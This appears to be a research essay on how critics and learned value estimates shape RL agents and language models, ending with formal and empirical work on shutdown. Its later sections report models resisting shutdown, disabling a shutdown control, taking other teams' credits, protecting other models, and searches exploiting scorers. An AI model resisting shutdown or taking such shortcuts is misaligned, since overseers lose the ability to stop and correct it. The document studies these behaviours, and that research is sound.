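In AlphaProof, a continuation value guides every search, but it doesn't reward a longer run. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this Google DeepMind system, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

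An action in AlphaProof is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic has a reward of −1, and an attempt ends when the proof is complete or the computing budget runs out. The value of a state is therefore the negative of the number of tactics left. If a problem splits into parts that all have to be proved, the longest part sets the value, so parts that need four and nine more tactics give a value of −9.

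The search converts this value into a positive score:

Q = γ^(−V−1)

With γ = 0.99, a branch with 5 tactics left scores 0.96, and one with 20 left scores 0.83. The search therefore favors the branch closer to a finished proof. It combines this score with the policy's probabilities, as AlphaZero does.

As with π∗0.6, these negative values don't lead AlphaProof to stop, because no tactic abandons the problem. An option to extend the computing budget would not score well, because using it would add a step, and the value reflects the number of tactics left in a proof but not the computing time left to find one. The network also learns from successful proofs and disproofs, so its value mostly reflects attempts that finished in time.

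AlphaProof deals with two weaknesses of other scorers. Lean computes the result of each tactic exactly and checks the finished proof, so the critic doesn't have to judge whether a proof is complete. When the search keeps returning to a state, AlphaProof samples more tactics there, so a tactic that the policy rarely suggests is more likely to appear. Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one processor raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on two of the benchmarks.

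For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem before it answers, which added another 15 points. This training updates its weights, so its critic can learn about a new situation.

### When scorers misjudge where to stop

A search can exploit a scorer's mistakes about length. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that searching against a process reward model could favour very short solutions or ones with needless steps.

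When a scorer grades individual steps instead of predicting success, the search can favor solutions that are too short or padded, depending on how the system combines the step scores. If the system multiplies them and each step gets 0.95, a two-step solution scores 0.90 and a ten-step solution scores 0.60, so the search will rank the shorter one higher even if it leaves out most of the argument. If the system averages the scores instead, two doubtful steps at 0.6 and 0.7 get 0.65, but adding eight restatements of the question at 0.99 each raises the average to 0.92. A scorer that predicts the final result has no built-in reason to reward either kind of solution, though it can still make mistakes.

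Some of those mistakes are about whether a solution is getting better or worse. *TPPO* (2026) compares PPO critics' predictions with estimates from sampled completions. In its examples, the critic predicts that a reasoning step helps when it actually hurts, or the reverse. Such an error could reverse a choice between continuing and stopping.

Optimising hard against a scorer makes its errors matter more. In one experiment in *Unlocking the Critic*, a frozen critic's score was the only reward for further training. The policy outperformed ordinary PPO at first, then lost the gain. When the score was reduced to pass or fail, training matched ordinary PPO.

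Policies also misjudge when to stop. *KARL* compares versions of its agent on questions for which all of them had found the necessary documents. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the untrained version made an average of 134 more searches after finding those documents, while the version trained for two rounds made about 57. These versions did not use the value model to pick their steps, so the improvement came from the policy alone.

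### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories' benchmark results sometimes depend on a scorer that ordinary users don't have. A third-party page, *SWE-bench*, summarises the April 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, including 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The results are averages over five trials with default sampling. Each average includes all five trials, so it doesn't depend on a scorer reranking them to pick the best one.

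Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also counts one attempt per problem unless it specifies otherwise. This rules out choosing among complete attempts, but not a selection step inside each attempt. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* attributes the results of this reasoning mode to "advanced parallel reasoning", and Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. Neither description mentions a learned scorer. A separate network might rank the ideas, or the model might compare them in its own reasoning, as KARL's policy does in another mode, where it reads several of its own answers and writes a final one.

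In May 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4* gave a more specific account of how the company obtained its "high compute" scores on SWE-bench Verified. The model made several attempts at each problem, Anthropic discarded those that broke existing tests, and an "internal scoring model" picked the best of the remaining attempts. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The figures don't separate the effect of the scoring model from that of the tests.

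Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* notes that Anthropic used the same kind of selection on three other benchmarks, and that users had no access to the version behind those scores. The scoring model was part of the benchmark system, not the product, and it ranked completed attempts, so it did not decide whether an attempt should continue. In its description, Anthropic does not explain how it trained the scoring model or whether the model could also have judged unfinished work.

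## What a policy can carry inside it after the critic is removed

An agent that runs no critic can still behave as if it valued continuing. The cancellation result shows only that, when no action affects the ending, an actor's average update contains no term for the value of continuing. It does not establish what the policy network computes to produce its action probabilities, or what the policy learned from other training, such as training on human-written text.

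### Value estimates inside language models

Researchers can look for a value estimate inside a policy by training a probe, a small extra network that predicts something from the policy's internal activity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used temporal-difference learning to train probes to predict whether a language model's answer would be correct. A value model estimates the same quantity, but the probe predicts it from the policy's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

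They call each number in that list a neuron. Using only the neurons with the largest probe weights, fewer than 1% of the total, they could predict about as well as with the full list. They named these value neurons.

Before the model starts to answer, the probe's predictions are modest. Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The average across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67. Question length, which requires no access to the model, scored 0.62 and beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest model. Some of what the probe reads early on may therefore be signs of a hard question. By the end of an answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

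Their argument for expecting value neurons starts from the formula for the best policy under an entropy bonus, which they offer as motivation, not proof. The formula is a weak reason to expect a policy to store the value of continuing, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

### Reading a value and using it

A probe can find information that the policy never uses. Suppose one neuron in the worker's policy network always outputs a tenth of the state's value. In an ordinary state, which has a value of 10, the neuron outputs 1, and a probe could recover the 10 exactly. But if the weights from that neuron to the action probabilities are zero, the worker would act the same way whatever the neuron's output.

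To test whether the model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them in one layer to zero and gave the model mathematics problems. They repeated this for four layers and compared the results with those of removing other neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy across the four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 1.2% to 37.0% |
| Random neurons | 73.4% to 77.0% |
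| Neurons that best predict the next token | 75.2% to 77.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that ignores rewards | 48.2% to 74.8% |

Removing value neurons also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, but had little effect on two tests of factual recall.

The model's reasoning clearly depends on these neurons, but not necessarily on the value estimate they carry, because setting a neuron to zero removes everything it carries. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, and partly because probes trained on different answers might select different neurons. The experiment also measured accuracy, which does not show whether zeroing the neurons would make the model more or less likely to stop.

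A second set of neurons tracks changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next, much as the temporal-difference error does. Xu and colleagues used a probe on these neurons to guide a search. The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph, and the search kept the one with the highest probe score. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for prompting the model to estimate how likely each candidate was to be correct.

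Developers can use this to build a scorer for a model whose critic nobody saved. A system that uses such a scorer consults a learned critic, even though the scorer's information comes from the policy's own layers.

### When the actor and critic shared layers

When an actor and critic share layers, deleting the critic's output after training leaves the shared features in place. Those features can encode the value of continuing, which does not cancel out of the critic's loss because the critic has to predict its absolute level.

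If both outputs use the neuron from the example above, with reading u, the critic's output is 10u and the log-odds of working instead of pulling the lever are 2.2u. In an ordinary state, u is 1, the value is 10 and the chance of working is 90%. Suppose the critic has learned from other warnings to predict low value when such a notice appears, so u falls to 0.1. The value drops to 1, which is correct for a worker that keeps working. The log-odds drop to 0.22, so the chance of pulling the lever rises from 10% to 45%, even if nobody computes the critic's output any more.

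This change in behaviour does not come from comparing the two options. The worker that receives −1 for each step of work could have the same neuron, with a critic output of −10u. Its chance of pulling the lever would also rise to 45%, although it would do better to let the run end. A value signal can therefore enter a policy and change its behaviour without making it favour the better choice.

### Lookahead learned inside a policy

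A policy network might also learn to do some planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines an agent called DRC that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. DRC has no separate world model or search program. Its network passes information through its layers three times before each move.

The researchers trained a simple probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. The probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the puzzle itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets,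 and replaced a route when it turned out to be blocked.

The researchers then changed the stored plans, and the agent followed the new ones. This is stronger evidence that an agent uses its stored information than the damage Xu and colleagues caused by removing neurons, because the behaviour changed to match the altered plans. DRC also solves more puzzles when given extra computing time, and it outperforms MuZero at Sokoban. A policy running alone can therefore plan when it acts.

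DRC's plans concern boxes and squares, though, and the probes did not test for an estimate of the value of continuing. The agent's input does not include a notice that the run is about to end. If someone added such a notice, the network would have to predict its effect using what it had learned from Sokoban's rules. MuZero's learned model had the same difficulty with the lever.

Chess networks provide similar evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style program, with its search turned off. In certain positions, the policy network's choice of move depends on internal information about later moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but this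 varies greatly with the position.

Leela's network probably learned some of this look-ahead by imitating the results of search, as AlphaZero's policy does. The rules of the games it trained on never changed. A network trained this way might look ahead to a checkmate but have no way to predict the effect of something new, such as an unfamiliar lever.

### Two formal predictions about shutdown

Two mathematical results make predictions about shutdown from nearly opposite assumptions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent a goal, represented as a reward function. Many reward functions are compatible with the agent's training, meaning that everything it did there was optimal under them. They assume that the agent learns one of these functions at random and also acts optimally for it in new situations.

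The agent then reaches a state unlike any in training. One action leads to shutdown, which gives its reward once. Other actions lead to unfamiliar states, some of which the agent can revisit indefinitely. Suppose that γ = 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of 5, and one of the other states gives 0.2 for each step spent there. Staying there forever has a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is less than 5, so the agent shuts down.

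If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives a reward of 0.2 and staying is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so both reward functions fit its training behaviour equally well. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, each reward function that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that do not. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit its training behaviour. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

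The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. The worker that received −1 for working behaved exactly like the worker that received 1, so its training is compatible with both reward functions. The assumption excludes the negative one, under which letting the run end was the better choice. The theorem also doesn't cover the worker at the notice, because the lever leads back to an ordinary state, whereas Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot return to any state from training.

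In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Thorstad argues that an agent can similarly learn general features of situations and infer that it should honour a new shutdown request. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the assumption as a simplification for later work to examine.

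Thorstad's objection is convincing for networks that generalise from familiar features, but generalising this way doesn't necessarily make them obedient. When the worker gets the notice, it keeps working out of habit, which happens to let the run end. If the notice were instead that the run would continue unless the worker stopped and pressed a button, the same habit would keep the run going.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a similar one. One of their results covers policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward. If all such policies shut down within an average of N steps, policies close enough to optimal will do so within N + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar environment.

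The theorem has an exception, called playing dead. The new environment may contain a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can eventually leave. A tiny change to the environment can then lead every nearly optimal policy to enter that state and never really shut down, so the theorem has to exclude such states.

Their other result covers a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input. For sufficiently small changes to the environment, the chance of eventually shutting down can fall by at most B times the size of the change, where

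B = K(1 + K) × (number of shutdown states), with K = 1/(1 − λ)

Here λ describes how slowly runs leave the states from which they can still reach shutdown. If a tenth of the remaining runs shut down at each step, λ is 0.9 and K is 10. With one shutdown state, B is then 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the chance of shutdown by at most 11 percentage points. If only a hundredth shut down at each step, B is 10,100 and the same calculation gives no useful limit. The measured size of a change also grows with the number of states in the environment. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too weak for practical use.

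The two sets of assumptions suit different agents. Gunter and colleagues apply the smooth-policy result to language models and other agents that sample from smoothly varying probabilities. The remaining entries in the table follow from how each agent chooses actions.

| Deployed agent | Optimal for a learned reward in a new situation? | Does a small change in input have a small effect? |
|---|---|---|
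| Actor that samples its actions | Not in general, because its weights are fixed | Yes, if the change is small enough |
| Greedy Q agent | Only if its values rank the new options correctly | No, because two nearly equal values can change places |
| Planner with a correct simulator and a long search | Yes, approximately | Not always, because a slightly better plan can replace the old one |
| Language model that samples its tokens | Not in general | Yes for each token, though effects can build up over a long answer |

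We can't predict from either result what the actor-critic worker will do. The worker is not optimal at the notice, so the argument from compatible goals does not apply. Its policy may be smooth, but nobody has tested it on a similar notice, so there is no known good behaviour to extend. Changing a few words can also change a language model's input a lot. For example, the model may represent "this run will end" and "this run will not end" very differently.

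### Training agents with a shutdown-delay button

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and A2C agents to collect coins in small grids. Each run ended after a set number of steps, but throughout training the agent could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The agent's input showed both the button and the time left.

In one grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the default time or press the button and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary reward for coins favours pressing the button, and the actor can learn this directly. The comparison agents, trained with an ordinary reward, nearly always chose the same run length in any given grid. Like the A2C agents in the off-switch gridworld, they had learned what the button does by pressing it in training. The new test grids had different layouts but the same kind of button.

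Cullen and colleagues wanted to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs but still collect coins well for whichever length they choose. Their reward, called DReST, pays less for a run length that the agent has chosen often. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid, and in run i a coin of value c pays

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ above. The agent has already chosen this run length n times, there are k possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. After three long runs in a row, collecting everything in another long run gives a reward of 0.9^1.5 ≈ 0.85, while collecting everything in a short run gives 0.9^(−1.5) ≈ 1.17. Dividing by m keeps a longer run from earning more just because it has more coins.

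Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. In new grids, the DReST agents averaged 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, out of a maximum of 1, while the ordinary agents scored close to 0. An agent that chooses between two lengths with probabilities of about 79% and 21% scores 0.75. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than the ordinary agents did, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C.

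Thorstad objects that this measure leaves out lost coins. An agent that chooses the short run half the time can leave many coins behind, and the designer of the grid can make this loss as large as they like. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the usual idea of usefulness, since an agent that maximised its coins would prefer the longer run whenever it yielded more of them.

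### The same training for language models

The language-model experiment is easier to misread because it had no comparison models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues used RLOO, which needs no critic, to fine-tune copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DReST reward, and compared them with the models as released by their developers. The difference measures the effect of the added training, but the released models' behaviour doesn't show what RLOO with an ordinary reward would teach a model about endings.

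In the training prompts, each model chose between good and bad options for a short run and a long one. On new prompts of this kind, the average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models still avoided the bad options almost completely.

In a harder test, the model could make a long run more likely, but only by accepting a lower score for each length of run. Suppose that leaving the ending alone gives equal chances of a short run worth 4 and a long run worth 10, for an average of 7. Influencing the ending gives a 10% chance of a short run worth 3 and a 90% chance of a long run worth 9, for an average of 8.4. An agent that maximises its average score would influence the ending, but a neutral agent would not, because it would score less at either length.

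| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, as released | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The share of prompts on which the model's most likely choice was to influence shutdown fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen, and from 53% to 0% for Llama. Fine-tuning without a critic can therefore greatly change a model's choices about how long a run lasts.

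The released models' figures can be explained without a learned value for continuing, because the prompt gives the scores and a model that does the arithmetic will find that influencing shutdown gives a higher score. A control test also suggests that Llama learned something broader than neutrality. After DReST, it was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score for both lengths. Qwen chose to influence shutdown in that case, as a neutral agent should.

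### How often language models resist shutdown

Frontier models sometimes avoid being shut down, at rates that depend heavily on the situation. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found rates of 88% to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found much lower rates for seven newer models, averaging 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings. No model exceeded 11.7% in any setting. Rates were usually higher when models could not check that the request was genuine.

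Ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to work out which instruction takes priority. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions. The resistance did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

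### Where the resistance could come from

The same DeepMind researchers found that the models always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished their task. This counts against a desire to keep running for its own sake. It doesn't rule out a learned value for continuing, because an agent rewarded only for finishing a task also gains nothing from continuing once the task is done. Both that value and a simple tendency to finish tasks would lead to resistance only before the task is finished.

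In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) provide further evidence for task completion. They gave ten models office and computing tasks in which a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's credits, could help. The models took them in 5.1% of runs. Blocking the permitted route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

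The effect of clearer instructions is also easier to explain by task-following than by a fixed preference for longer runs, because clearer instructions don't change how much work is left unfinished. But a value estimate inside a language model could also depend on the instructions if following them had affected the model's chance of success in training.

Models may also have copied the behaviour from human writing. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running, possibly because their training data contained many examples of people protecting one another. Gunter and colleagues describe a language model that seeks power only because it is imitating a character who does. They expect it to be less dangerous than a power-seeking agent trained on real results, because the character might pursue power within a story. If models were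 imitating stories about machines that fight for survival, we would expect them to resist more when they learn that they face replacement, but the DeepMind researchers did not find this.

A model that reasons in words can also decide to pull the lever by reading the notice, recognising that its job is unfinished, and concluding that it should pull the lever first. The written reasoning takes the place of a planner's model, and the goal comes from the instruction to finish the job. This requires no estimate of future reward and no previous experience of levers. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because of its token budget, and it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

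Such statements are only partial evidence of what caused the behaviour. In the software-repair setting of the same study, 52% of noncompliant responses gave no justification. In the other two settings, 22% and 26% put the task first, while many others questioned whether the request was genuine. A model that doubts a request is genuine may ignore it without placing any value on continuing.

An experiment could test whether a model's response to a shutdown request depends on a hidden value estimate or on its written reasoning. When the request arrives, researchers could slightly raise or lower the activity of the value neurons while keeping the instructions and written reasoning the same. If the model's willingness to stop changed with the estimated chance of success, and changing other neurons by the same amount had no such effect, the value estimate would be influencing the choice. If only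 changes to the written reasoning affected the model's willingness to stop, that reasoning would be the more likely cause.
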